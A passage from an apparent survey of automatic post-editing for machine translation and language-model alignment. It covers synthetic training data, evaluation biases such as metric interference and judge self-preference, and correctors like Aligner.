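The last row adds another kind of synthetic triplet. Deoghare and colleagues took half a million English sentences from each language's synthetic data, Hindi and Marathi, and machine-translated them into the other language. An English–Marathi triplet could then become a Hindi–Marathi one, with a machine-translated Hindi source and the same Marathi draft and post-edit. Adding these triplets lowered TER by about half a point in each language. Giving the corrector the other language's translation next to the draft helped slightly less, and the gain in Marathi was not significant.

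Other additions to the labelled corrector helped. Training it to estimate quality at the same time improved TER by 1.29 points for Hindi and 1.44 for Marathi, and adapting the corrector to each subject improved it by about 0.4 points. These results may be hard to repeat with less closely related languages. The Marathi drafts also have the same baseline TER as the contest's development set, on which Huawei's 2023 system gained far more than on the test set.

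### Why train on synthetic triplets first?

Researchers usually train a corrector on synthetic triplets first and then on human ones. The synthetic triplets are numerous enough to teach it to read two texts, copy words and write fluent sentences. It learns from the human triplets which mistakes the base system actually makes and how much a post-editor changes. The human triplets come last because the final stage of training strongly influences how heavily the corrector edits. In the subtitle experiments of Chollampatt and colleagues, a corrector trained only on synthetic triplets made the drafts worse, but adding synthetic triplets to human corrections helped slightly.

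Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz trained their draft-reading network on the larger filtered set for four days, then switched to the smaller set plus 20 copies of each human triplet. The copies made up about 31% of this mixture, compared with only 2% if each triplet had appeared once. The network's scores jumped after the switch. Starting directly with the smaller mixture made it overfit sooner, meaning it began to memorise the training examples instead of learning corrections that work on new text.

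Later teams added more training stages. In 2018 Pohang University trained on progressively smaller sets, starting with 4.4 million round-trip triplets. In *IIT Bombay's WMT22 Automatic Post-Editing Shared Task Submission*, Deoghare and Bhattacharyya (2022) first trained a network to translate English into Marathi. They then added an encoder for the draft and trained on synthetic triplets in several steps, followed by human ones. They also filtered the data with LaBSE, a model that compares the meaning of sentences in different languages. Yu and colleagues followed the shorter two-stage recipe for Huawei's 2023 entry and enlarged the human set using Google Translate.

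Another way to keep the kinds of data apart is to label them. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence trained one corrector for both halves of the 2018 contest and put a label in front of each draft giving the type of translation system and the collection that the triplet came from.

Teams also filter out extreme examples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that in 2023 Korea University used TER and COMET to look for triplets whose drafts were nearly perfect or needed complete rewriting. In its early tests, the gain came from removing the heavily edited triplets. Near-perfect drafts are worth keeping because a corrector can learn from them when to leave text alone.

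### Corrections written by a language model

A strong language model can correct a real draft directly. Aligner used some models this way to correct chatbot answers. In machine translation, the source text can be real and the draft contains a translation system's actual mistakes, so only the post-edit is artificial. Unlike an independent translator, the model can also keep the good parts of the draft.

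*North Small Translate* describes how the Canadian company Cohere produced training data this way in 2026. An internal system wrote a draft and a stronger language model revised it. An automatic judge then scored both versions without a reference, and Cohere kept the pair only if the revision was better, concentrating on large improvements. The trained model saw each remaining triplet in two formats:

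- The blind format gives the source and the draft, as in ordinary post-editing.
- The span-marked format also marks the errors in the draft and labels each one major or minor.

For the gifts sentence, the span-marked draft might look like this, with brackets in place of Cohere's own tags:

Die Geschenke [major: in mein] Haus schicken?

The blind format teaches the model to find errors as well as fix them. The span-marked format lets it focus on fixing them, but also teaches it to rely on marks that may be wrong in practice. Cohere also used a strong language model to make its training marks. In its early experiments, training on human error marks alone was only slightly better than no such training, possibly because annotators marked errors inconsistently.

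This method also yields fewer corrections when the drafts are good. After its first round of training, Cohere's model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error. Cohere therefore selected documents that an early version of the model had translated badly.

It also used corrections to improve the translator. The translator wrote a draft, a judge marked the errors and a third model repaired them. The marking and repair were repeated until no major error remained, for at most ten rounds. Direct preference optimisation then trained the translator to prefer the repaired version to its draft. Each draft came from a recent version of the translator, so the examples showed mistakes it still made. This avoided the problem of outdated corrections that Amazon had faced.

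This stage raised the model's score on the WMT 2025 test from 76.2% to 80.1%, according to an automatic judge. Cohere calls the corrected drafts the main driver of the stage, but it also used other preference data and does not report a test without the corrections.

The finished model can also mark and revise its own translations. On the 2026 test set, doing so raised its average score from 83.6 to 84.4, but the share of glossary terms it used correctly fell from 89.7% to 87.9%. Cohere doesn't report separate results for the blind and span-marked formats, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

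### Does the writer's style carry over?

A corrector trained on a language model's revisions could learn that model's habits and mistakes. To test this, researchers could have people and a language model correct the same drafts, train identical correctors on the two sets of corrections, and compare their errors and wording on new text. No such test appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, though there are some related results.

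Cohere's reinforcement learning stage used a language model as a judge to score translations, and the model being trained got worse in a few languages with little training data. Cohere attributes this to the judge's poor grasp of those languages. A judge that decides which corrections to keep could do similar harm by accepting bad revisions or rejecting good ones. In Cohere's own check, its judging method agreed with human annotators on only 51.0% of comparisons between translations, compared with 44.9% for xCOMET.

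The evaluation may also miss an inherited style, because Cohere used language model judges both to select training examples and to score the finished model. If the judges in both steps favor the same wording, a model that learns it will score higher even if readers don't prefer it.

*Lost in Literalism* (2025) studies how supervised training affects translation style and measures "translationese", the unnatural wording typical of translated text. More than 40% of GPT-4's translations showed substantial signs of it. Language models produced more natural translations when they revised their own work, so these revisions could in principle make better training examples than the first attempts. But more natural wording isn't always a necessary correction, so a corrector trained on such revisions might learn to rephrase sentences that were already acceptable.

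*BYOL* (2026), a paper on adding languages to language models, includes a post-editing prompt with instructions to make minimal edits and not change style or sentence structure unnecessarily. GPT-5.2 received much the same instructions in the Sinhala study and still rewrote too much, so the prompt alone can't guarantee suitable training examples.

The same study suggests that a model trained on corrections doesn't always learn to make the stylistic ones. In a sample of 200 literary sentences, Wijesiri and colleagues classed 82 of the human edits as changes of style. After training on corrections from the same project, Gemma left the draft unchanged in 56 of these cases and matched the human edit in only one. The post-editors may have been too inconsistent for it to learn from. Corrections from a single language model could be more consistent, which would make both its useful corrections and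 its bad habits easier to learn.

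## How should a correction be judged?

A corrector that has learned a particular style will score well or badly depending on whose wording the test uses as its standard. Most automatic post-editing contests use human post-edits, which share most of their words with the drafts, rather than independent translations, which are written without the draft. A corrector that rewrites more freely therefore loses points, even if its version is right.

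The German question about the gifts shows the difference. Suppose a cautious corrector adds the missing opening but leaves "mein Haus" ("my house"), while a bolder one writes a correct sentence with a different structure. The table gives the TER of each output against the human post-edit ("Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken?"), against an independent translation invented for this example ("Schickt er die Präsente zum Haus?"), and against both together. With two references, TER is the number of edits needed to reach the closer one, divided by the average length of the two.

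| Version | Post-edit | Independent translation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: Die Geschenke in mein Haus schicken? | 62.5% | 86% | 67% |
| Cautious: Wird er die Geschenke in mein Haus schicken? | 25% | 71% | 27% |
| Bold: Schickt er die Geschenke zum Haus? | 37.5% | 14% | 13% |
| Human post-edit | 0% | 57% | 0% |

The cautious version scores better against the post-edit, even though it still sends the gifts to the wrong house, while the bold version scores much better against the independent translation. The independent translation isn't a neutral reference either, since the human post-edit has no errors but scores a poor 57% against it because this particular translator happened to write "Schickt", "Präsente" and "zum". Using both references gives the most sensible order here, though two references cover only a few of the many correct translations.

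### Did the reference matter in 2018?

Chatterjee and colleagues scored all the 2018 entries in these three ways. For the phrase-based drafts, the main entries finished in the same order each time, and human raters, who gave scores from 0 to 100, agreed with that order:

| Phrase-based drafts | TER, post-edits | TER, independent | TER, both | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Edinburgh | 18.00 | 42.66 | 17.03 | 93.3 |
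| Fondazione Bruno Kessler | 18.94 | 43.74 | 18.18 | 90.8 |
| Pohang University | 19.72 | 43.95 | 18.90 | 90.0 |
| Saarland University | 22.69 | 46.08 | 21.98 | 86.1 |
| German Research Center for AI | 24.19 | 47.98 | 23.68 | 77.8 |
| Untouched drafts | 24.24 | 48.33 | 23.76 | 75.9 |

For the neural drafts, the order did change:

| Neural drafts | TER, post-edits | TER, independent | TER, both | Human rating |
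|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fondazione Bruno Kessler | 16.46 | 42.26 | 16.03 | 90.4 |
| Microsoft and Edinburgh | 16.50 | 42.15 | 16.05 | 91.1 |
| Pohang University | 16.71 | 42.20 | 16.23 | 90.4 |
| Untouched drafts | 16.84 | 42.24 | 16.27 | 90.2 |
| Saarland University | 17.23 | 42.51 | 16.81 | 90.0 |
| German Research Center for AI | 18.86 | 43.79 | 18.41 | 89.5 |

The official winner, from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, scores 0.02 points worse than the untouched drafts when the references are independent. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this difference as an improvement, but their own scores show a loss. None of the top three entries differed significantly from the drafts on that measure, nor did any of the human ratings. So the choice of reference affected the ranking only where the correctors had achieved very little.

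Comparing the columns also gives some idea of what a corrector learned. The best system on the phrase-based drafts improved TER by 6.24 points against the post-edits and 5.67 against the independent translations, and BLEU by 9.53 and 6.51. Chatterjee and colleagues take the extra gain against the post-edits as a sign that the system had learned the post-editors' style. But style can't explain all of the improvement, since most of it appears with either reference.

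They used the combined references to look for harmless over-editing. Adding the independent translations lowered TER by 0.48 points for the drafts and by 0.97 for the best system, so some of that system's changes that counted as errors against the post-edits alone were probably acceptable wording.

Lavie and colleagues had professional translators write most of the 2025 references from scratch. For the 2026 evaluation contest, WMT switched to references that were either post-edited from machine translations or generated and selected automatically. A post-edited reference is likely to favour the system that wrote its draft and any systems with similar phrasing.

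### Better translations with lower BLEU scores

The clearest disagreement between people and a metric comes from a Google paper, *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (2019). Freitag, Caswell and Roy trained a Transformer as a post-editor to turn stiff, translated-sounding German into natural German. They made round-trip translations of 216.5 million sentences from German news and trained the model to recover the originals. The training data contained no English and no human corrections.

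They tested it on news from the 2014 to 2017 WMT translation contests. About half of each test set started as English articles, which people had translated into German. The other half started as German articles, which people had translated into English, so there the reference was the original German. Freitag and colleagues scored the two halves separately for two base systems, one trained only on existing translations and a stronger one that also learned from large amounts of German text. These are the average BLEU scores:

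| | Originally German | Originally English |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker system, untouched | 27.7 | 33.1 |
| Weaker system, post-edited | 33.3 | 29.8 |
| Stronger system, untouched | 34.4 | 34.3 |
| Stronger system, post-edited | 35.7 | 30.7 |

The same post-editor raises BLEU on one half of a test set but lowers it on the half originally written in English. The largest drop was on the 2016 test, where the weaker system's score fell from 38.2 to 32.2.

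Crowd workers saw no such harm. Three of them rated each sentence's fluency from 1 to 5 and judged whether it contradicted the source. On the same half of the 2016 test, average fluency rose from 4.49 to 4.59, and the share of accurate sentences rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. Human-judged quality improved in 13 of the 16 English–German comparisons and fell very slightly in the other three, all with the stronger system, although Freitag and colleagues write that it improved "in all cases".

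The proposed explanation is that human translations also sound translated. Translators and machines both tend to follow the structure of the source, so a literal machine translation can share many word sequences with a translated reference. A post-editor that makes the output sound more natural breaks up those sequences and lowers BLEU. When the reference was originally written in German, the same changes bring the output closer to it.

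To check this, they trained a reverse model to turn natural German into round-trip German. On the originally English half, it scored higher than the normal post-editor, at 30.6 compared with 29.8 for the weaker system. On the originally German half, it scored 25.1, compared with 33.3. This fits their explanation but isn't very strong evidence, since even the reverse model scored below the unedited drafts on the English half. Some of the loss may come from changing the text at all.

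The gains in human ratings were also small, and Freitag and colleagues report no significance tests for them. The accuracy question would detect a contradiction but perhaps not a missing phrase. Still, a fall of six BLEU points would normally suggest serious damage, and the raters found none. Some corrections were plainly right. For "Obama receives Netanyahu", the base system wrote "erhält", which is used for receiving a parcel, and the post-editor changed it to "empfängt", which is used for receiving a guest.

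Freitag and colleagues suggest reporting results separately for the two halves of the test set. They don't recommend testing only on the half that was originally German, because nobody normally needs to translate a translation back into its original language, and translated sources may be easier to translate.

### Conflicting metrics in the 2025 contest

The 2025 correction contest ranked its entries by COMETKiwi, which uses no reference. Lavie and colleagues also scored them with two measures that compare the text with an independent human translation. One was BLEURT, a learned metric. The other was chrF, in a version that also counts words for the languages written with spaces. The table shows the average change from the drafts:

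| System | COMETKiwi | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey 1 | +0.020 | +0.010 | –0.577 |
| Phrase 1 | +0.003 | –0.011 | +1.066 |
| Baseline, Gemma edits the draft | 0.000 | –0.004 | –0.348 |
| Baseline, Gemma translates from scratch | 0.000 | +0.003 | +3.670 |
| Pacifico | –0.006 | –0.024 | –1.374 |
| Phrase 3 | –0.006 | –0.118 | +1.226 |
| Phrase 2 | –0.010 | –0.116 | –0.184 |
| Surrey 2 | –0.011 | –0.011 | –4.851 |

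The entry that won on COMETKiwi made the drafts slightly less similar to the references, as measured by chrF. The baseline that ignored the draft and translated the source again had the largest chrF gain, but its average COMETKiwi score was the same as the drafts'. Among the six contest entries, excluding the baselines, Phrase 3 ranks first on chrF but last on BLEURT. Surrey 1 was the only entry to improve on the drafts in BLEURT.

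Some of the chrF figures look wrong, however. Surrey 1's average comes entirely from a loss of 3.460 points in Czech. Its change is exactly 0.000 in each of the other five languages, which is hardly possible for a system that replaced about half the drafts. Pacifico lost 42.9 points in Russian on a scale of 0 to 100, which would mean it had wrecked the text, but its BLEURT score fell by only 0.039. There may be an error in the calculation, or some of the figures may not be ordinary averages. The BLEURT scores look more plausible, and they are enough to show that the metrics disagree.

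Lavie and colleagues also estimated how far apart two translation systems must score before there is an 80% chance that human ratings differ significantly too. For COMETKiwi, the gap has to be 0.048, more than twice the winner's gain of 0.020. The estimate is only a rough guide here, because it comes from comparing whole translation systems rather than drafts with their corrections. But without human ratings, a gain of 0.020 on this metric is weak evidence of a visible improvement.

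### Using the same metric to guide and judge

The 2025 winner used COMETKiwi to choose its outputs, and the contest then scored them with the same model. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this "metric interference" in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It occurs whenever the metric that scores a system, or a closely related one, has also influenced what the system wrote. The researchers all worked at Unbabel, which develops COMET, so they were partly criticising their own product.

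A short calculation, not from the literature, shows why the score rises even if quality doesn't. Suppose the corrector's version is exactly as good as the draft, and the metric scores each with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 0.03. The system keeps whichever version scores higher, which will often be the one with the luckier error. On average, the higher of two such errors is 0.56 standard deviations above zero, so the selected text appears to gain

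0.56 × 0.03 = 0.017

Suppose a metric scores a draft and five new translations, all equally good, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. Picking the highest-scoring of the six would give an apparent gain over the draft of 1.27 × 0.03, or 0.038, on average. A second metric with unrelated errors would show no gain on average.

Pombal and colleagues measured the effect with Tower, a translation model from Unbabel. It wrote 20 translations of every sentence, and a metric compared each translation with the others and picked the one with the best average score. These are the results for English–Chinese:

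| Selection method | COMET | COMETKiwi | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single translation) | 87.22 | 81.23 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 81.95 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 81.65 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

The translations selected using each metric scored highest on that metric. COMETKiwi scores also rose in both cases, even though COMETKiwi wasn't used for selection, because it resembles the other learned metrics in design and training data. Scores on metrics that match words and characters fell by three to five points.

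Those falls alone don't prove that the translations got worse, since Freitag and colleagues had seen BLEU fall while human ratings rose. So Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human scores on English–Chinese data from the WMT 2024 contest, and found that selection had inflated COMET scores there too. In that contest, a version of Tower that selected its translations with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

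Interference through training data seems milder. When researchers used metrics to select training examples for a small Gemma model, each metric again tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selection. But the model trained on COMETKiwi's selection also beat the one trained on a random selection on every measure, including BLEU and chrF. The improvement was probably real, and the scores are unreliable mainly for deciding which metric selected the best examples.

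Judging with a different metric from the one that guided the system only partly avoids the problem. In the 2024 data, Pombal and colleagues scored metrics by how closely their confidence in each ranking matched that of human raters, with 1 being a perfect match. For pairs of systems that included the COMET-guided Tower, COMET scored 0.828, while two other learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, scored 0.820 and 0.822, so switching to either would not have helped.

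Their own remedy is a program that learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not influence. The program then uses those metrics to estimate a fairer score for the system whose COMET score is in doubt. The gain is very small for the extra work. Agreement with human raters rose from 0.678 to 0.685 for comparisons among the strongest systems, but hardly changed over all pairs.

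A more practical precaution is to use several kinds of metric and human raters. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses COMETKiwi alone to select translations, then evaluates them with five other metrics, including BLEU and a version of chrF. Human raters also scored the English–Japanese translations.

### Do language model judges prefer their own style?

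Language models used as judges have the same weakness. Pombal and colleagues let Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text, select Chinese–English translations. The average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. The pattern was similar when a second judge, InstructScore, selected and scored the translations.

Prometheus hadn't written those translations, so this doesn't show that a judge prefers its own writing. As evidence of that preference, Pombal and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Panickssery and colleagues and by Verga and colleagues, which found that language model judges tend to favour answers from their own model family. They cite Agrawal and colleagues for the same tendency in translation.

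If a GPT model rewrites a draft in its usual style and another GPT model prefers the result, the draft may have been wrong, or the judge may just favor familiar wording. Using a judge from another model family reduces the risk of this bias but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies may share training data and preferences.

### Fluent text that drifts off the source

A corrector can also score well with text that has nothing to do with the source. CoDrift, the 2025 set of drifting translations that COMETKiwi often scored highly, has 3,326 test cases. To build them, its makers used language models to write several fluent but irrelevant continuations for each source sentence, varying their length and closeness to the topic. Lavie and colleagues report that MetricX and another estimator, ReMedy, often gave these translations high scores too, but they don't give the rate.

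Correctors make this kind of mistake. Kim and Kim's example, in which a corrector turned a six-word headline into two sentences about the World Bank, is close to a CoDrift case. A corrector that uses an estimator to choose its output could accept such text, and a contest that ranks entries with the same estimator might then reward it.

Counting edits works well here because TER penalises a whole extra sentence, even though it handles good paraphrases poorly. Suppose a corrector translates the question about the gifts perfectly and then adds "Die Familie freut sich schon auf das Weihnachtsfest." ("The family is already looking forward to Christmas.") That adds nine words, counting the full stop, to a reference of eight, so the TER is 9 ÷ 8, or 112.5%, which is worse than the untouched draft's 62.5%.

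### Gain per edit

WMT (2025) asked for good corrections "with as few changes as possible", but COMETKiwi scores don't depend on how much a corrector changed. The contest therefore also reported the gain-to-edit ratio:

gain-to-edit ratio = [COMETKiwi(correction) – COMETKiwi(draft)] ÷ TER(draft, correction)

These invented examples show how the ratio behaves:

| Corrector | Gain | TER from draft | Ratio |
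|---|---|---|---|
| A fixes a comma | +0.005 | 1% | +0.50 |
| B fixes one serious error | +0.020 | 10% | +0.20 |
| C fixes everything | +0.060 | 40% | +0.15 |
| D does a little harm with few edits | –0.010 | 10% | –0.10 |
| E does the same harm with many edits | –0.010 | 50% | –0.02 |

The ratio is useful for comparing two correctors with the same gain, since the one with fewer edits scores higher. When the gains differ, it can mislead. Corrector A has by far the best ratio but leaves the serious errors in place, and C, whose text most readers would want, comes third.

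When gains are negative, making more changes for the same loss improves the ratio. D and E do equal harm, but E looks better because it made five times as many changes. In the official results, Phrase 2 lost 0.010 on COMETKiwi and Phrase 3 lost only 0.006, but Phrase 2 got the slightly better ratio, –0.024 against –0.025. These figures imply that Phrase 2 had edited about 42% of the text and Phrase 3 about 24%.

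The score also depends on how the ratio is averaged across sentences. Suppose a corrector gains 0.01 on one sentence by editing 2% of it, and loses 0.10 on another by editing 50%. The ratios are +0.5 and –0.2, which average +0.15, although the corrector did more harm than good. Dividing the average gain by the average TER gives –0.17. WMT does not specify which calculation it means. For sentences that the corrector left unchanged, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the organisers also need a rule for those.

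The ratio also has every fault of COMETKiwi, including its tendency to score drifting text too highly. Reporting the gain and the amount of editing separately avoids most of these problems and adds only one column.

### What should a test report?

Every test should include the do-nothing baseline, scored on the same sentences and with the same measures as the corrections. The difference in scores also needs a significance test. Chatterjee and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test sentences and checks how often one version beats the other. If the corrector is a strong translator, its own translation from scratch is a useful second baseline, because it shows whether the draft contributed anything.

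An evaluation should also report how many sentences the corrector improved, how many it worsened, and how many it changed without affecting the score. An average gain of one point could come from small improvements everywhere or from many repairs alongside some serious new errors, and a user may accept one but not the other. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe changes that leave TER the same as a "grey area" that only people can assess.

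Even the sentences that TER classifies need some human checking. On the phrase-based drafts of 2018, the main entry from the German Research Center for AI improved 469 sentences and worsened 457 by TER, which looks like almost no net improvement. But human raters scored its output significantly higher than the drafts, at 77.8 against 75.9.

Reporting results separately by draft quality shows where a corrector is safe to use, which overall scores don't show. *LangMark* separates segments that a linguist edited from those the linguist left alone. Most models kept high chrF scores where no edit was needed and did worse where one was, especially in short segments with little context. *LangMark* also warns that a model can score well by making a few safe edits, while one that finds more errors can score worse because it doesn't fix them exactly as the linguist did.

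For the human comparison, raters should see the source along with the draft and the correction, unlabelled and in random order. They need the source because a fluent correction can hide a change in meaning. Showing them only the sentences that changed saves effort, as long as the final figure includes the unchanged ones too. Including human post-edits among the versions, as Chatterjee and colleagues did, shows how much room for improvement remains.

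Small differences take a lot of ratings to detect. If people really prefer the correction in 60% of pairs, a test needs about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level. If they prefer it in 55%, the test needs about 780.

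## How have correctors been used to align language models?

The best-documented corrector for alignment is Aligner, from Peking University. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) train it in three sizes, with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and use it to correct 11 language models. Aligner reads only the question and the answer, so, like most translation post-editors, it can correct a system's output without access to the system's internals.

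In one example from the Aligner paper, a parent reports catching a daughter watching YouTube after forbidding it. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answered that the parent should take away her tablet. Aligner's version acknowledged the parent's anger, then suggested discussing the rules and letting the daughter earn the tablet back. Alpaca's answer had no error as clear as a translation that says "my house" instead of "the house". Many of Aligner's changes are to tone and judgement, and people disagree about these more than they do about mistranslations.

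### Who wrote Aligner's corrections?

Ji and colleagues trained Aligner on 50,000 triplets of a question, an answer and a corrected answer. They collected about 27,000 questions from public datasets and had eight open models answer them. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. Ji and colleagues don't account for the other 23%, which may be answers they left unchanged because the answers already met their standards.

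The two language models were instructed to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible, add no outside information and leave harmless answers alone. The human annotators had more freedom. They first wrote a harmless answer, then used it to write a correction that was also helpful. A model trained on the triplets may therefore learn two different amounts of editing.

### Copying first, then correcting

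The training loss is the usual one for a post-editor that reads both texts:

loss = –average of log P(correction | question, answer)

Ji and colleagues point out that this takes a one-line change to ordinary fine-tuning code, because the only difference is that the input contains the answer as well as the question. They also show why training doesn't need the base system's weights. Write *x* for the question, *a* for the base system's answer and *c* for the correction. The two models together could arrive at *c* from any answer *a′* that the base system might give, so

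P(c | x) = Σ P(c | a′, x) × P(a′ | x) ≥ P(c | a, x) × P(a | x)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the right-hand side is one of its terms. Training Aligner raises the first factor of that term, which raises the lower bound on the probability that the whole system produces the correction. The second factor depends only on the base system, so it stays fixed.

Aligner first learns to copy answers unchanged, as a warm-up, and then learns to correct them. Ji and colleagues tried using 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the 50,000 training triplets for the warm-up and found that it improved the final corrector. They put the best amount at 10,000 to 50,000 examples, although the most they tried was 25,000.

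"Aligner: Efficient Alignment by Learning to Correct" argues that correcting is easier than answering, because the corrector can concentrate on human values and leave the content to the base system, so a small model should be enough. The closest test of this claim compares Alpaca-7B corrected by Aligner with Alpaca-7B fine-tuned on the same data. The corrected answers scored 23.1 points higher on helpfulness but only 0.4 higher on harmlessness. That supports the claim for helpfulness, though the corrected version also benefits from running two models.

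The claim is weaker where a correction needs knowledge, because the goal of a correct answer doesn't help a small model find the mistake in a larger one's algebra. On a test of school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner improved the answers of the eight open base models by between 2.4% and 12.8%, but those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 by less than 0.4%.

Ji and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside Aligner that controls how much it edits. Strengthening the pattern made Aligner edit more, and weakening it made Aligner copy more of the original answer. This could work like the adjustable penalties in translation, but they measured only how much Aligner edited, not whether editing less gave better answers.

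### Results on 11 base models

GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with the original, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The score is

score = (wins – losses) ÷ (wins + losses + ties) × 100%

Zero is the do-nothing baseline. The table averages the 7-billion-parameter Aligner's scores on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of mostly harmful questions.

| Base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
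|---|---|---|
| *No dedicated safety training* | | |
| Alpaca-7B | +36.6 | +58.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | +19.2 | +22.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | +29.8 | +17.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | +25.0 | +44.8 |
| *Open models trained for safety* | | |
| Beaver-7B | +15.4 | +9.0 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +7.1 | +14.8 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +17.8 | +19.5 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | –0.7 | +3.3 |
| *Commercial models* | | |
| GPT-3.5 | +8.9 | +8.2 |
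| GPT-4 | +17.5 | +26.9 |
| Claude 2 | +63.9 | +36.2 |

Harmlessness rose by an average of 36.0 points for the first group and 11.6 for the second. Ji and colleagues call the safety gains for the Llama 2 and Beaver models modest. As in translation, the corrector had less to repair when the drafts were better, and it barely improved the answers of Llama2-70B-Chat.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 don't fit this pattern, since their developers had also trained them for safety. One reason may be that they often refused harmful requests in very few words. When GPT-4 answered a request for brothels in Tokyo with "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", the 13-billion-parameter Aligner turned the refusal into a paragraph of warnings and advice. The original contained nothing harmful, so a judge who prefers the longer version is rewarding the added explanation. Aligner's corrections increased the average answer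 length from 26 to 90 for Claude 2 and from 80 to 128 for GPT-4 (the paper gives no unit), but reduced it from 286 to 210 for Llama2-70B-Chat.

The paper's abstract reports an average gain in helpfulness of 68.9%, based on tests of empathy and dialogue summarising. The average gain on the two sets in the table is much smaller, at 21.9%.

### Did the tests count needless changes?

Ji and colleagues did not report how often Aligner changed a good answer without improving it, and readers can't work it out from their score. Suppose one corrector improves 60 of 100 answers and worsens 40, while another improves 20 and leaves the other 80 as good as before. Both score +20%, but the first has an edit precision of 60% and the second has 100%.

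Instructing GPT-4 to avoid ties wherever possible made this worse. A harmless rewording could then count as a win or a loss, depending on which version GPT-4 happened to pick.

However, the gains did not depend only on GPT-4's judgement. Ji and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores for the smallest Aligner with human scores on four of the base models, and the two were close. On harmlessness, for example, GPT-4 scored the corrections of its own answers at +29.2%, and people scored them at +25.4%. The four models did not include Claude 2, which had the largest gain in helpfulness.

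### An independent test of Aligner

A year later, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter Aligner on three base models that had no alignment training, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*. A panel of three language models preferred the corrected answer in 89% to 95% of cases, depending on the question set. The judges often disagreed, but the result supports Aligner's main claim for weak base systems.

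The corrector's special training may not have been necessary. When the researchers prompted the ordinary chat version of Llama 3 8B to correct the same answers, the panel preferred its corrections to the originals in 95% to 99% of cases. A second panel, of models trained to score answers, also gave Llama 3 the higher win rate on five of the six question sets.

Azmat and colleagues also asked 313 forbidden questions and scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (most harmful). Their results allow a comparison with improving the base system, since each base model also has a chat version that its developer trained to follow instructions:

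| Base model | Uncorrected | With Aligner | Developer's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.305 | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.446 | 0.079 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.390 | 0.026 | 0.665 |

For Llama and Granite, the chat version was safer than the corrected base model. Aligner made a large difference for Mistral, whose chat version was more harmful than its base model. A corrector is evidently most useful when the developer has done little safety training and the user can't do more.

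The same study gives some idea of how often Aligner rewrites answers that were already safe. Azmat and colleagues wanted to test whether Aligner could recognise harm, but it didn't give yes-or-no answers, so they treated a near-copy of the original answer as a verdict of "safe" and a substantial rewrite as "harmful". An answer counted as rewritten if the new version's BLEU similarity to the original was below about 0.5. The study doesn't report the shares below, but they follow from its precision, recall and accuracy figures.

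| Answers from | Safe answers rewritten | Harmful answers nearly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 31% | 15% |
| SafeRLHF | 59% | 13% |
| XSTest | 22% | 10% |

With ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, the shares of safe answers that count as rewritten fall to 23%, 48% and 16%. Not all of these rewrites were needless, because Aligner is also meant to make safe answers more helpful. But its warm-up on copying didn't teach it to leave every safe answer unchanged.

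### A corrector that finds its own training pairs

Aligner needed people or stronger models to write corrections. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, had earlier trained correctors without any. Despite the title, the corrector is a separate model. Its training works like this:

1. The base system writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A program scores every answer, for example by checking whether a calculation gives the right result.
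3. The program pairs worse answers with better ones to the same prompt. The worse one serves as the draft and the better one as the correction.
4. The corrector trains on these pairs, and its own outputs join the pool for the next round.

Some pairs come up more often in training than others:

P(pair) ∝ exp(α × improvement + β × similarity)

Here α and β are adjustable weights. The first term favours corrections that raise the score a lot, and the second favours those that stay close to the draft. The second term has the same purpose as filtering out heavily edited triplets in translation.

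In one experiment, the models solved arithmetic problems by writing short programs. A draft might work out how many minutes somebody spends grooming her dogs when the question asks for hours, and the corrector adds a line that divides by 60. Welleck and colleagues tested the corrector on all drafts and then only on the wrong ones, which acts as a perfect gate. The gap between the two results shows how many correct drafts it spoiled:

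| Problems | Drafts correct | After correcting all | After correcting only wrong drafts | Correct drafts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (simple) | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 1% |
| Four arithmetic sets | 49.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% | 10% |
| GSM8K (hardest) | 8.6% | 21.3% | 24.2% | 35% |

On the hardest problems, the corrector more than doubled the number of right answers, but it also made about a third of the already correct drafts wrong. This did little damage only because so few drafts were correct to begin with. If the corrector fixed and broke a better base system's drafts at the same rates, it would do more harm than good once about a third of them were correct.

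Welleck and colleagues also trained a corrector to make text less toxic. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic fell from 52.0% to 2.6%, with almost no loss of fluency. However, they used the same toxicity detector, Google's Perspective API, to select the training pairs and score the results, so the true improvement may be smaller.

### Revising answers against evidence

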